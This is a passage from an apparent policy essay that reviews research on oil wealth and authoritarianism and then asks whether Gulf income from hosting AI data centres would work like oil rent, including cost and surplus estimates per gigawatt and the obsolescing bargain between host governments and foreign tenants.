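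Another problem is that Ross measures oil relative to the size of the economy, so his figure rises if a government drives other businesses away. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions cause dependence on resources. This objection matters less in the Gulf, where oil income has been high per person as well as relative to the economy.

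### Why following one country can give a different answer

Two hypothetical countries both scored 2 out of 10 in 1970. By 2000, the one with oil scored 3 and the one without scored 8. A researcher who compares only the 2000 scores sees a gap of 5 points and suspects oil. Another who follows only the oil country sees its score rise by 1 point and concludes that oil did no harm. A third who compares the changes in both countries finds that the oil country gained 5 points less than the other.

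Each method can mislead. The country without oil may have had an older parliament or a more democratic neighbour, so a simple comparison could make oil look like the cause of a difference that had another cause. Following one country avoids this problem because its geography and early history stay the same, but other things change over time. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes the columnist Thomas Friedman's view that freedom in Russia has moved in the opposite direction to the oil price since Gorbachev. The Soviet Union also collapsed during that period, so the effect of the oil price is hard to separate from the effects of the collapse.

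Researchers usually combine the two approaches by giving every country its own baseline, which they call a fixed effect:

democracy score = country's baseline + effect of the year + b × oil income + effects of other factors

The baseline accounts for anything permanent about the country, and the year effect accounts for anything that happened everywhere at once, such as the end of the Cold War. The estimate of b then comes from changes within countries. In a footnote to his 2001 article, Ross reported that when he added baselines, oil was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced a result of that size.

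In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the theory that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. They argued that earlier studies covered too few years and missed permanent differences between countries. Their own data ran from 1800 to 2006 and covered up to 163 countries. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Higher resource income went with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main regression, which accounted for permanent differences between countries, they found a very small positive relationship between oil and democracy.

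### The reply by Andersen and Ross

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that no country produced oil before 1860, and that only four produced a significant amount as late as 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took over their countries' oil industries. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, the effect cannot show up in 19th-century data, and including those years could hide an effect that appeared later.

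They therefore let their estimate of oil's effect differ before and after about 1980. Their simplest evidence is the share of dictatorships that became democracies in an average year. Oil here includes gas, and dollar values are adjusted for inflation.

| Yearly oil production per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| More than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| More than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

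Small yearly differences add up. At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil had about a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years. The chance was about 29 percent for one that produced more than $100 of oil per person, and about 15 percent for one that produced more than $500.

These raw figures do not account for other differences between countries, but the result held when Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own regression, with its baselines and its controls for democracy in neighbouring countries. They also explained that the 53 histories were misleading because they covered only countries with oil. Many of those countries did become slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

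Andersen and Ross's reply is convincing on that point but less so on the cause. They concede that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible. Most of the takeovers happened between 1973 and 1976, but the estimated effect peaks in the mid-1980s, around the time the oil price collapsed. They suggest that governments needed years to gain control of the money, and that savings and borrowing protected them when prices fell. Oil states may also have resisted the democratic wave of those years for a different reason, such as military protection from the United States. Oil would still be part of the explanation, but a ruler who depends on foreign protection is easier for the protector to influence than one who needs only oil money.

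The size of the effect also depends on the date chosen for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984.

Other researchers have mostly sided with Andersen and Ross. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) pooled about thirty studies and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy on average, though it varied between regions. Traviss Cassidy's *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (2019) estimated the effects of oil using the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations in which oil can form. Because governments can decide how hard to look for oil but cannot choose their geology, this method reduces the risk that bad government explains the oil figures. The paper found that oil production held back democracy and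 increased corruption. Haber and Menaldo were right that the early evidence was weak, but their conclusion that oil has no effect now looks wrong for the period since about 1980.

### How much of the evidence comes from the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have a lot of oil and have never been democracies, so they could account for much of the correlation by themselves. Ross checked for this by adding a separate term for the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula. The estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent but remained statistically significant. Oil therefore seems to affect government outside the peninsula too, though by less than the original estimate.

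The same test weakens the case that oil alone explains the Gulf's low democracy scores. Saudi Arabia's oil exports were equal to 34 percent of its GDP. When the regression includes a separate term for the peninsula, that much oil lowers the expected democracy score by about half a point, while being on the peninsula lowers it by 3.7 points. These two effects are hard to separate because nearly all the countries on the peninsula have a great deal of oil. The peninsula term could also reflect monarchy, British rule or anything else these countries share. The UAE is missing from Ross's ranking of the 25 states most reliant on oil, probably because figures were unavailable, so it may have contributed little to the study.

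The Gulf probably matters even more to the results for the largest producers. Andersen and Ross list 11 countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person in 1970, and six of them are Gulf monarchies. None of the six became a democracy, so together they could account for as many as 132 of the years without a transition in the bottom row of the table. Andersen and Ross tried different dates, time lags and measures of oil, but they don't describe rerunning the analysis without the Gulf monarchies.

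If the general result depends heavily on the Gulf states, using it to predict how they will behave is partly circular. It amounts to saying that Saudi Arabia is likely to remain undemocratic because countries like Saudi Arabia have. A result that holds without the Gulf would be better evidence, because researchers could then test the pattern on countries they had not used to find it.

Studies that follow countries over time have the opposite difficulty with these three states. On Polity, the democracy scale behind most of this research, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have had the lowest possible score throughout, and the UAE has been slightly above it. Oil rose from about $10 a barrel in late 1998 to more than $140 in mid-2008, but none of the three scores changed. This is weak evidence against what NYU DRI describes as the "First Law of Petropolitics", the idea that autocrats with oil crack down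 harder as prices rise. It is weak because a country with the lowest score cannot fall further, and the scale may not capture changes in how harshly a government treats its critics.

### Rulers with oil stay in power longer

A dictatorship can end in democracy or in another dictatorship. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes studied these outcomes separately in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015). After accounting for permanent differences between countries, they found that oil helped regimes survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, such as army officers planning a coup. Dictatorships also spent more on their armed forces when oil income rose, which may have kept officers loyal.

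This finding matters more to a foreign developer than most studies of democracy do, because a new dictator may cancel the old one's contracts. It suggests that a company signing a long agreement in Abu Dhabi can expect to be dealing with the same ruling family when the agreement ends. A tenant unhappy with how the family treats outsiders therefore cannot count on a change of government to solve the problem.

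Oil has not always kept rulers in power, however. The oil-exporting monarchies of Iraq, Libya and Iran fell in 1958, 1969 and 1979, Iran's after several years of very high oil income. The families that govern Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have kept power since those states were founded or became independent, though individual rulers have changed. In 1995, Qatar's crown prince deposed his father. Studies of this kind would normally count that as the same regime continuing, but a tenant whose protection depended on the father would have had reason to count it as a change of regime.

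### Why a ruler with oil allows less press freedom

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin offered an explanation of censorship in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In their model, a dictator needs officials to do their jobs but cannot see which of them are working. Newspapers that report on bad roads and empty clinics help the dictator find lazy officials, and the others work harder because they fear exposure. A secret service could watch the officials instead, but it might collude with them.

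The same articles also tell the public how badly the country is run, which could lead to a revolt. In simplified form, the dictator gains from a free press only if:

value of better government > added chance of losing power × value of staying in power

Suppose a free press would give a dictator better officials, worth $10 billion to the dictator, but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a revolt. If staying in power is worth $100 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion, so the dictator gains by allowing the press. If oil raises the value of power to $400 billion, the expected loss rises to $20 billion, and the dictator gains by censoring it. Oil money also keeps coming when officials work badly, so better government is worth less to the dictator than it would be in a country that depends on taxing its businesses.

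The evidence fits the model fairly well. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin gave each country its own baseline and found that the media were less free where there was more oil, especially in dictatorships. The main weakness is that press-freedom scores are expert judgements, and experts who already think of oil states as closed may rate them as less free. *The Political Economics of Non-Democracy*, a later survey of research on dictatorships by Egorov and Sonin, describes the same trade-off between restricting the media and running an efficient bureaucracy.

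The model suggests that a ruler would treat private and public reporting on an AI cluster differently. Abu Dhabi's rulers want the campus to work, so they need to hear about failures. But American tenants can report these to them directly, and the monitoring system that G42 agreed to build is meant to inform officials in Washington. Neither channel informs the Emirati public. A ruler could therefore accept close private monitoring while preventing journalists from writing about the same site. The monitoring would even make a free press less valuable to the ruler, because it would supply some of the same information without the political risk.

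### Oil and the release of official statistics

The research closest to oversight is about whether governments publish basic facts about themselves. Williams (2011), in *Shining a Light on the Resource Curse*, noted that many people had called on resource-rich countries to be more transparent, but that nobody had shown they were less transparent than others. Using an index of how much data each government releases to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he found that countries with more income from resources released less.

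In *Do Natural Resources Inhibit Transparency?*, Mohtadi, Ross and Ruediger (2015) used the same index for 1970 to 2010. Because a secretive government might hide its oil income, they calculated the value of each country's oil from production figures and world prices. They confirmed the result for oil but not for other minerals. Part of the reason may be that oil states seldom need loans from the two institutions that receive the data.

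Governments released less data where oil made up a large share of the economy. A high value of oil per person had no such effect in most of the world, but in the Middle East and North Africa both measures were associated with less disclosure. Oil also had a much larger negative effect on disclosure in that region than in the rest of the world. This supports a pessimistic forecast for the Gulf, but it may partly reflect something else that countries in the region share.

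The index is a narrow measure because it tracks only how many statistics a country publishes. A government can send the IMF hundreds of tables on trade and inflation and still conceal what its security services do. Mohtadi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between the index and a separate index of how open governments are about their budgets. Squaring that number gives the share of variation the two have in common, about a third. The correlation with a survey of business people about the transparency of government policy was only 0.18, which means a shared variation of about 3 percent.

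Governments can promise more openness without governing any better. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, countries agree to disclose information about their oil, gas and mining industries. *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* (2016) describes research on the first 16 countries to meet the initiative's standard. On most measures of government and development, they did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. A similar disclosure standard for data centres could still help an inspector who can use the information, but publishing it would probably not change how the host government behaves.

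### Oil exporters and binding agreements

The second prediction about AI clusters was that the host would resist binding outside inspection. Ross and Voeten studied something fairly similar in *Oil and International Cooperation*. They compared petroleum's share of each country's exports with the international organisations the country joined, sorting the organisations by how much independence members give up. States that relied more on oil exports joined fewer international organisations and were less likely to accept the authority of international courts or agree to binding arbitration with foreign investors.

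Oil reduced countries' cooperation by at least about as much as democracy increased it. The effect remained when Ross and Voeten allowed each country its own baseline level of cooperation and when they removed the Middle East from the data. Of the findings about oil, this one is therefore the least circular when applied to the Gulf.

Ross and Voeten think most governments accept outside rules because they want foreign investment and access to foreign markets. Oil exporters can get both without accepting those rules. Companies from China, India and Malaysia invested in Sudan's oil between 2000 and 2009 despite war and sanctions, and Venezuela kept attracting oil investment while it expropriated more than a thousand companies. Because importing countries need oil, they seldom put tariffs on it. Even Norway, a democracy with a long record of diplomacy, voted against joining the European Community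 in 1972 and the European Union in 1994. Ross and Voeten call their evidence for this explanation only suggestive.

If this explanation is right, the finding may not apply to AI chips, which the Gulf states have to buy from a supplier that can refuse to sell. The historical pattern is a better guide to how the Gulf states would respond to a future international AI inspectorate that had no chips to offer.

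Ross and Voeten also expect oil states to join organisations that impose few obligations. Their example is OPEC, the oil exporters' group, which rarely enforces its production quotas. Pax Silica fits this description because it gives nobody a right to inspect a data centre. But more than a dozen countries with little or no oil have also joined, so Emirati and Qatari membership is weak evidence of any effect of oil.

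Signing a treaty also doesn't guarantee that a government will obey it. Garcia Sanchez (2016), in *The Hydrocarbon Industry's Challenge to International Investment Law*, argues that investment treaties rarely stop developing countries that depend on oil and gas from taking more of a foreign investor's profits. His argument concerns disputes over oil, where there is a lot of money to take, but a developer in Abu Dhabi should still be wary of assuming that an arbitration clause would protect its equipment.

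### From an average to three countries

In his 2013 review, Ross considers the evidence robust for two harmful effects of oil besides longer-lasting authoritarian governments. Oil increases some kinds of corruption, and under certain conditions it leads to violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The conflict finding has little bearing on the three Gulf monarchies because they are rich. Corruption matters more for oversight because inspectors need accurate records, and an official who takes bribes may alter them.

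Ross is not a neutral judge of this research, because he wrote or co-wrote four of the studies described above. A mistake in how he thinks about oil could affect several of them. This concern is smaller because Andersen and Ross obtained their result from their opponents' data, and Egorov, Guriev and Sonin independently reached a similar conclusion about the media.

Andersen and Ross estimate that since the mid-1980s, oil income has explained about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries, or about 4.5 percent if it affects only the authoritarian ones. So even if oil has a real effect on average, someone who knew only that a country had oil would predict changes in its politics slightly better than chance.

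Direct evidence from the Gulf can answer many questions about oversight without a prediction based on averages across oil states. For example, voters in the three states plainly cannot remove the ruler. G42's record on its licence conditions is also better evidence of how it will handle them next year than the average behaviour of Angola and Venezuela. The averages are more useful where the Gulf has no record, and they support some of the five predictions better than others. Low public disclosure has the most support, from studies of both the press and official statistics. Resistance to binding inspection has some support, although the chip trade may reverse the usual incentives. None of these studies tests whether oil states channel contracts through the ruler's companies or use civilian computing for surveillance.

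The regressions also give a rough estimate of how a decline in oil would affect democracy. If Saudi Arabia's oil exports fell by an amount equal to 20 percent of its GDP and nothing else changed, Ross's 2001 estimates imply that its democracy score would rise by between 0.3 and 0.7 points out of 10 over five years. The range depends on whether the calculation includes the separate term for the Arabian Peninsula. Even a very successful move away from oil is therefore unlikely, by itself, to give the kingdom a parliament that could question an AI project before the first chips are retired.

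## Whether income from hosting AI works like income from oil

Gulf governments hope that hosting AI will replace some of their oil income. If the new income worked like oil income, the politics that researchers associate with oil could outlast the oil. But a data centre's owner can receive billions of dollars from tenants without earning any economic rent, because most of the money may go on chips, buildings and electricity.

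### Who pays, who works and who collects

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state requires that only a few people produce the rent, and an AI computing cluster fits this condition even better than oil does. A finished 1-gigawatt site needs perhaps a few thousand workers at most, and in the Gulf many of them would be foreigners. Much of the site's value comes from engineers in California and Taiwan who never visit it.

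Beblawi also required the rent to come from abroad, and whether hosting income does depends on the tenants. OpenAI or an Indian bank would bring in foreign money, but an Emirati ministry renting chips from G42 would only move the state's own income from one account to another. A host without foreign customers may still fill its data centres, but what it earns will not be a substitute for income from oil.

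The government must also be the main recipient. The Saudi state directly holds nearly 81.5 percent of Aramco, and the Public Investment Fund holds another 16 percent, according to Invezz's *Saudi Aramco's profit falls 12% in 2025, announces $3B buyback* (2026). Humain and Qai also belong to state funds. G42's ownership is more mixed, and if it sold a majority stake to American companies to keep its licence exemption, most of its profit would go to those companies.

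The remaining condition is that rent must predominate in the economy. That depends on how much a cluster earns above its costs.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion to build, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. The owner has to recover this money before the equipment becomes obsolete, and also needs a normal return, meaning what the money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. A formula like the one for mortgage payments combines the two:

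yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the equipment's life in years. For hardware, Epoch AI uses a yearly charge of 24 percent of the purchase price, which is consistent with a life of about five years and a return of a little over 6 percent. It uses 13 percent for buildings, which last longer. The hardware therefore costs $7.2 billion a year and the rest of the site costs $1.8 billion.

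Electricity costs much less. Epoch AI assumes that servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average and that cooling and other equipment adds 14 percent. On those assumptions, total consumption would be about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, gives the Saudi tariff for cloud computing as $0.048 per kilowatt-hour, so the yearly bill would be about $340 million.

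With a small allowance for staff and upkeep, the total is about $9.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's full model of an American site, which uses somewhat different prices, gives $8.5 billion. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, so how long the chips last affects the cost far more than the price of power does.

Newer chips do not seem to change the costs much. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site to spend $1.3 billion a year on power and lose six times that to hardware depreciation, or about $9 billion in total.

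### What a gigawatt earns

Techflie (2025), a blog, cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that a gigawatt requires more than 1 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the core of AI chips. Nvidia's large current chips have two dies each, so a gigawatt of servers holds about 500,000 chips. The Saudi plan used earlier as a rule of thumb has fewer chips per megawatt, probably because its power figure covers the whole site or allows for chips that draw more power. If tenants rent all 500,000 chips around the clock, each dollar of the hourly price per chip brings in about $4.4 billion a year.

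Prices depend heavily on contract length. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, give July 2026 prices for Nvidia's GB300 chip and describe guarantees under which Nvidia promises to rent the chips itself, at a low price, if the owner cannot find other customers. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) interprets one reported contract as about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts of total power, or roughly $11 billion per gigawatt of server power.

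| Terms | Price per chip per hour | Yearly income from 1 GW | Surplus after costs of $9.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's guarantee, a low example | $2.36 | $10bn | $1bn |
| Long contract, late 2025 | about $2.60 | $11bn | $2bn |
| Six-year contract, July 2026 | about $4.00 | $18bn | $8bn |
| One-year contract, July 2026 | $6.75 | $30bn | $20bn |
| Large capacity at short notice, 2026 | about $11 | up to $50bn | up to $40bn |

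The last row comes from *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), which describes SpaceX charging Anthropic and Google three to four times what other providers were asking. Either side can cancel these deals with 90 days' notice. Most owners could not offer such terms because their lenders insist on multi-year contracts. A Gulf company with state money behind it might be able to, if it had spare capacity already built and the export licences allowed it.

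The surpluses in the table are probably too high. Nishball and colleagues calculate a return of zero or slightly less at Nvidia's guaranteed price, which implies costs perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion higher than those in the table. Investors may also want more than a 6 percent return on a site that Iranian drones could reach, and the extra would be payment for risk, not rent. At $4.00 an hour, the site also loses money if tenants rent less than about 54 percent of its capacity.

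High prices may not last either. The median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips and sellers changed in between (Sarı, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*). But by the end of November, SpaceX had cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic was returning some of them (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Brokers also see AI start-ups quietly looking for people to take over their servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

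Economists use the term "quasi-rent" for a surplus that lasts only until supply catches up. The owner of a cluster in 2026 may be earning a large quasi-rent, but it is a poor basis for a rentier state, which needs income that lasts for decades.

### What a year of Saudi oil earns

The same calculation for Saudi oil gives a much larger surplus. Aramco produced 10.7 million barrels of oil and other liquids a day in 2025, according to OGN's *Energy major funds broad investment plan alongside dividend distribution*. The average crude price in Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* was $69.20 a barrel, so the year's output was worth about $270 billion.

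Pumping the oil costs roughly $3.50 a barrel, or $14 billion. Aramco spent $37.8 billion on exploration and production equipment, which can stand in for depreciation. Aramco reported a 20.2 percent return on capital in 2024, and its net income was about $106 billion, so its capital was roughly $525 billion. A normal return of a little over 6 percent on that capital is $34 billion.

270 − 14 − 38 − 34 = about $184 billion

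This figure is rough because it values all output at the crude price, although Aramco sells some of it for less at home. It also counts the cost of gas equipment against oil, which skews the figure in the opposite direction. The estimate is in the right range, since the Saudi finance ministry recorded oil revenue of about $202 billion in 2024, when prices were higher.

One year of Saudi oil therefore produces about as much surplus as 23 gigawatts of fully rented clusters at $4.00 an hour, if the state owns all the chips. The oil surplus is also more secure, because no competitor can copy the geology that makes Saudi oil cheap to pump, while anyone with enough money, power and an export licence can build another data centre.

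A host could still mistake its cash income for rent if it overlooks the need to replace hardware. To stay in business, the owner of a one-gigawatt cluster has to spend another $30 billion or so on hardware about every five years. Before the owner sets anything aside for new chips, the cluster brings in about $17 billion a year at $4.00 an hour. Aramco aims for $10 billion to $11 billion of operating cash flow from each million barrels a day of added crude capacity, according to Quartr's *Saudi Arabian Oil Company (2222) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. By that measure, a gigawatt looks more lucrative than a large oil field, even allowing for the tax Aramco pays.

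### Who keeps the surplus

If tenants bring their own chips, the host supplies only the site and the power, which cost it about $2.1 billion a year. Even if it charged tenants 50 percent above cost, its surplus would be about $1 billion, and most of the $8 billion would go to the owner of the chips. Companies already finance chips and data centres separately. Epoch AI describes an arrangement for Anthropic in which roughly $35 billion of debt finances more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and about $15.2 billion of loans to other borrowers finances 1.43 gigawatts of data centres.

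Nvidia earns its share when it sells the hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimates, according to Techflie, that graphics processors make up about 39 percent of spending on a data centre and that Nvidia's gross margin is about 70 percent. On a $44 billion site, Nvidia would earn about $12 billion before paying for research and other overheads. Nvidia can also take a share of later income from the companies whose rentals it guarantees. In one of Nishball and colleagues' examples, this averages about 18 percent. A Gulf host with its own money would not need the guarantee and could keep that share.

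The developer may gain the most. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic can take in more than $100 billion a year by selling the output of a 1-gigawatt cluster. After $18 billion in rent, the developer would have over $80 billion left, from which it must also pay for research, staff and training new models. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that developers cut their prices sharply in 2026 as they competed with each other and with cheaper open models. Some of the surplus may therefore be going to their customers.

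A host that wants income comparable to oil has to own the chips or a share of the developer. Owning the chips brings more of the surplus but also the risk that prices fall, while a host that only leases out buildings has a safer but much smaller income.

### Whether hosting could dominate a state budget

Luciani's threshold for an allocation state is 40 percent of revenue, which for Saudi Arabia in 2024 was about $134 billion. Earning that much from hosting would take 17 gigawatts, each producing a surplus of $8 billion a year. Humain's target is 6 gigawatts by 2034. If Humain owned every chip and prices stayed at $4.00, 6 gigawatts would produce a surplus of $48 billion a year, or 14 percent of Saudi revenue in 2024. At Nvidia's guaranteed price, the surplus would be about $5 billion.

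Qatar's budget is smaller, so hosting income could more easily make up a substantial share of its revenue. The agreement with Washington gives Qai about 100,000 chips, which would use a fifth of a gigawatt by this estimate. At $4.00 an hour, they would earn a surplus of $1.6 billion, about 3 percent of the revenue Qatar budgeted for in 2025.

Hosting does not yet meet Beblawi's condition that rent must predominate, and under current plans it would supplement oil income. A long chip shortage could change that, but the Gulf states would have to own far more chips than the US government is known to have approved.

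### Saudi Arabia as a landlord

Jesse Marks, writing for the Arab Gulf States Institute, argues that Saudi Arabia is becoming an AI landlord that owns the buildings and provides the power while its tenants bring the chips, models and customers. Humain's plan to buy 600,000 chips shows that it wants to be more than a landlord. But Marks's description fits some Saudi projects, and in those the kingdom would keep the smaller share of the surplus.

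The state also makes electricity cheap. Marks compares the Saudi cloud tariff of $0.048 per kilowatt-hour with an American industrial average of about $0.09, and cites an estimate by the Saudi research centre KAPSARC that building and running a data centre costs 30 percent less in Saudi Arabia. Electricity alone cannot explain such a large saving, because the lower tariff saves about $300 million a year per gigawatt, or 3 percent of the total cost, and even free power would save only about 6 percent. KAPSARC may have left out the cost of the chips or counted other kinds of support.

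A subsidised tariff would also lose the state about $230 million a year on each gigawatt if electricity from a new power plant cost $0.08 per kilowatt-hour to supply. That loss is equal to nearly a quarter of a landlord's $1 billion surplus. If the tenant were American, the kingdom would be using oil wealth to subsidise a foreign company instead of collecting rent from one.

KAPSARC projects that AI data centres could use up to 11.6 percent of Saudi electricity by 2030 if growth is high. The kingdom generates somewhat over 400 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so that share would supply about 7 gigawatts of servers. Humain aims for only 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, so the high scenario looks unlikely. Marks is right that the subsidy becomes harder to hide as it grows, because the government would eventually have to charge data centres, other industries or households more. Households would have a reason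 to object, since cheap power is one of the benefits they get from oil.

It is also uncertain who would rent so much capacity. According to Marks, American developers have committed most of their training to other suppliers through 2027. Companies that want to run finished models are a larger market, but they care about price and delay, and can choose sites in Virginia, Dublin or Singapore instead of the Gulf. Nishball and colleagues add that firms selling access to finished models refuse to sign contracts longer than a year. Regional customers are more dependable but may be too few for Humain's targets.

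Marks thinks Chinese AI companies would be the most natural customers, because they are short of computing power. They are also the customers Washington is least likely to accept. Humain has said that it will not build on Chinese technology, but it would not break that promise by renting American chips to a Chinese company.

### Clusters as a way to spend oil money

A defender of the theory could reply that the surplus hardly matters, since oil pays for the clusters. The Public Investment Fund finances Humain directly, a state infrastructure fund has committed $1.2 billion, and the energy ministry is adding power plants. On this view, AI computing extends rentier politics as a new city or an airline does, by letting the ruler decide who gets the contracts.

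*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), supports part of this. It argues that Gulf governments can fund strategic projects against market signals. In its example, the planned Saudi city of Neom, the state kept investing although private money lagged and costs led it to scale back several parts. Neom is a single case, chosen because it was well documented, but it shows that a Saudi AI project could continue for years without making money.

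Clusters are a poor way to spread money among citizens. About $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a one-gigawatt cluster goes to imported hardware. The full $44 billion could instead pay 220,000 citizens $40,000 a year for five years. If rulers are using AI projects to buy support, they are probably buying it more from business partners, officials and the US government than from the public. Projects that depend on oil money, unlike those that are profitable on their own, are also vulnerable to a fall in the oil price.

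### The intelligence curse

The "intelligence curse" argument extends rentier theory to every country. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how the tax base could shrink:

highest possible labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

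Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, including AI systems, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, raising α from 40 to 80 percent cuts the maximum from 46 percent of GDP to 18 percent. A government in that position would have to find money elsewhere, and AI companies would be an obvious source.

Income from AI might not give a government the same independence as income from oil. Oil under a state's own territory keeps its value with little effort, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of rivals. The companies would also be taxpayers with considerable bargaining power, so a government that relied on five of them might ignore its citizens but would have to listen to the companies.

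Existing institutions matter too, as they did in Norway. Marks describes Ireland as a cloud landlord that has gained little technological depth from decades of hosting American companies. About ten large companies, mostly American multinationals, pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, yet Ireland is still a democracy. It is only a partial test of the intelligence curse, though, because Irish voters still pay most of the other taxes, and the curse concerns a future in which they would not.

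The argument would probably change less in the Gulf than elsewhere, because the three governments already depend little on taxing citizens' work. Host states' income from AI also depends on where governments tax it. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the final use of models, which the user's country would collect. If an Indian customer used a model running in Abu Dhabi, India would get the money. If many countries adopted such a tax, host states would have less income from AI.

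### Compute and oil as strategic goods

Compute is most like oil in how it is used. CSIS notes that both need huge upfront investment, that governments restrict trade in both, and that civilian economies and armed forces depend on them. But a country can control oil by controlling the land above it, whereas compute has several chokepoints, including chips, software and energy. The Gulf states have energy and sites, but other countries control most of the rest.

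The war with Iran showed one result of this difference. Aramco's output fell from 12.8 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to 9.5 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its adjusted profit still rose by $8.2 billion to $33.4 billion because oil prices went up, according to Argus Media's *Aramco profit up, export capacity unmoved* (2026). If Gulf data centres lost a quarter of their capacity, their owners could not expect higher prices to make up for it, because the region would have too few of the world's chips to move the price much, even on Soliman's optimistic forecast.

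Marks suggests that Saudi Arabia hopes to influence the long-term cost of compute, as OPEC does with crude oil. OPEC raises the price by holding back supply, and its members can still sell the oil they leave in the ground later. If Humain switched off a gigawatt of its own chips to raise prices, it would still bear about $9 billion a year in capital costs for the hardware and buildings, and it could never sell the lost computing time.

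## Who can put pressure on whom once the chips are installed

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which foreign oil and mining companies lost bargaining power to host governments after they had invested. Before it builds anything, a company can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the wells are in the ground, the company cannot take them away, and the government can raise taxes, demand a share or take over the business. If the same pattern applies to AI clusters, Gulf governments will gain power over their American tenants as the data halls fill up, and the promises they made in 2025 will become less reliable each year.

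*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two other reasons why such bargains become harder to sustain over time. If an investment turns out more profitable than expected, the original terms look unfair, especially if the company sends large profits home. Local firms also learn the business, so the government needs the foreign company less.

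### How the bargain changed in oil

Early oil concessions were very generous to the companies. In 1901 Iran gave a British investor the right to look for oil across about 500,000 square miles for 60 years, in return for cash, shares and 16 percent of the profits. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, foreign companies boycotted its oil, and two years later American and British intelligence agencies helped overthrow its prime minister.

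*Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) argues that the threat of Western force protected oil companies until about 1968. The paper uses data on 3,494 oil and gas assets of the seven largest Western companies. In the early 1960s, these companies invested at the same pace whether or not a host government faced strong checks on its power. After 1968, they invested more slowly where checks were weak, and projects there took about two years longer to reach two-thirds of their output. The delay helped protect the companies, because a government that expects future investment has a reason not to seize existing assets.

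Many governments took over anyway. Algeria took 51 percent of its French oil companies in 1971, and Libya nationalised BP's business the same year. Saudi Arabia moved more slowly, buying 25 percent of Aramco from its four American owners in 1973 and reaching 60 percent by 1974, according to the Saudi Gazette. Saudi Aramco's *1980s*, a company chronology, dates full ownership to 1980, with financial effect backdated to 1976. Aramco got its first Saudi president in 1984. In 1988 the kingdom created a state company to replace Aramco, which the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role* described as part of a 15-year effort. Abu Dhabi never bought out its partners completely, and foreign companies kept 40 percent of its main onshore concession.

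The Gulf states' takeovers of foreign oil holdings are the best precedents for AI because the same ruling families made the decisions. They paid for what they took and kept using foreign expertise for as long as they needed it. An AI developer in the Gulf should therefore probably worry less about sudden seizure than about repeated polite requests for better terms.

Ownership did not at first give oil states full control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI deals with oil concessions and notes that governments had little real authority over a company if they could not examine its operations, regardless of the terms of their new contracts. The paper sees a similar weakness in countries that buy "sovereign" AI from American firms, because a cloud company can still cut off its customer's access.

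### When governments nationalise

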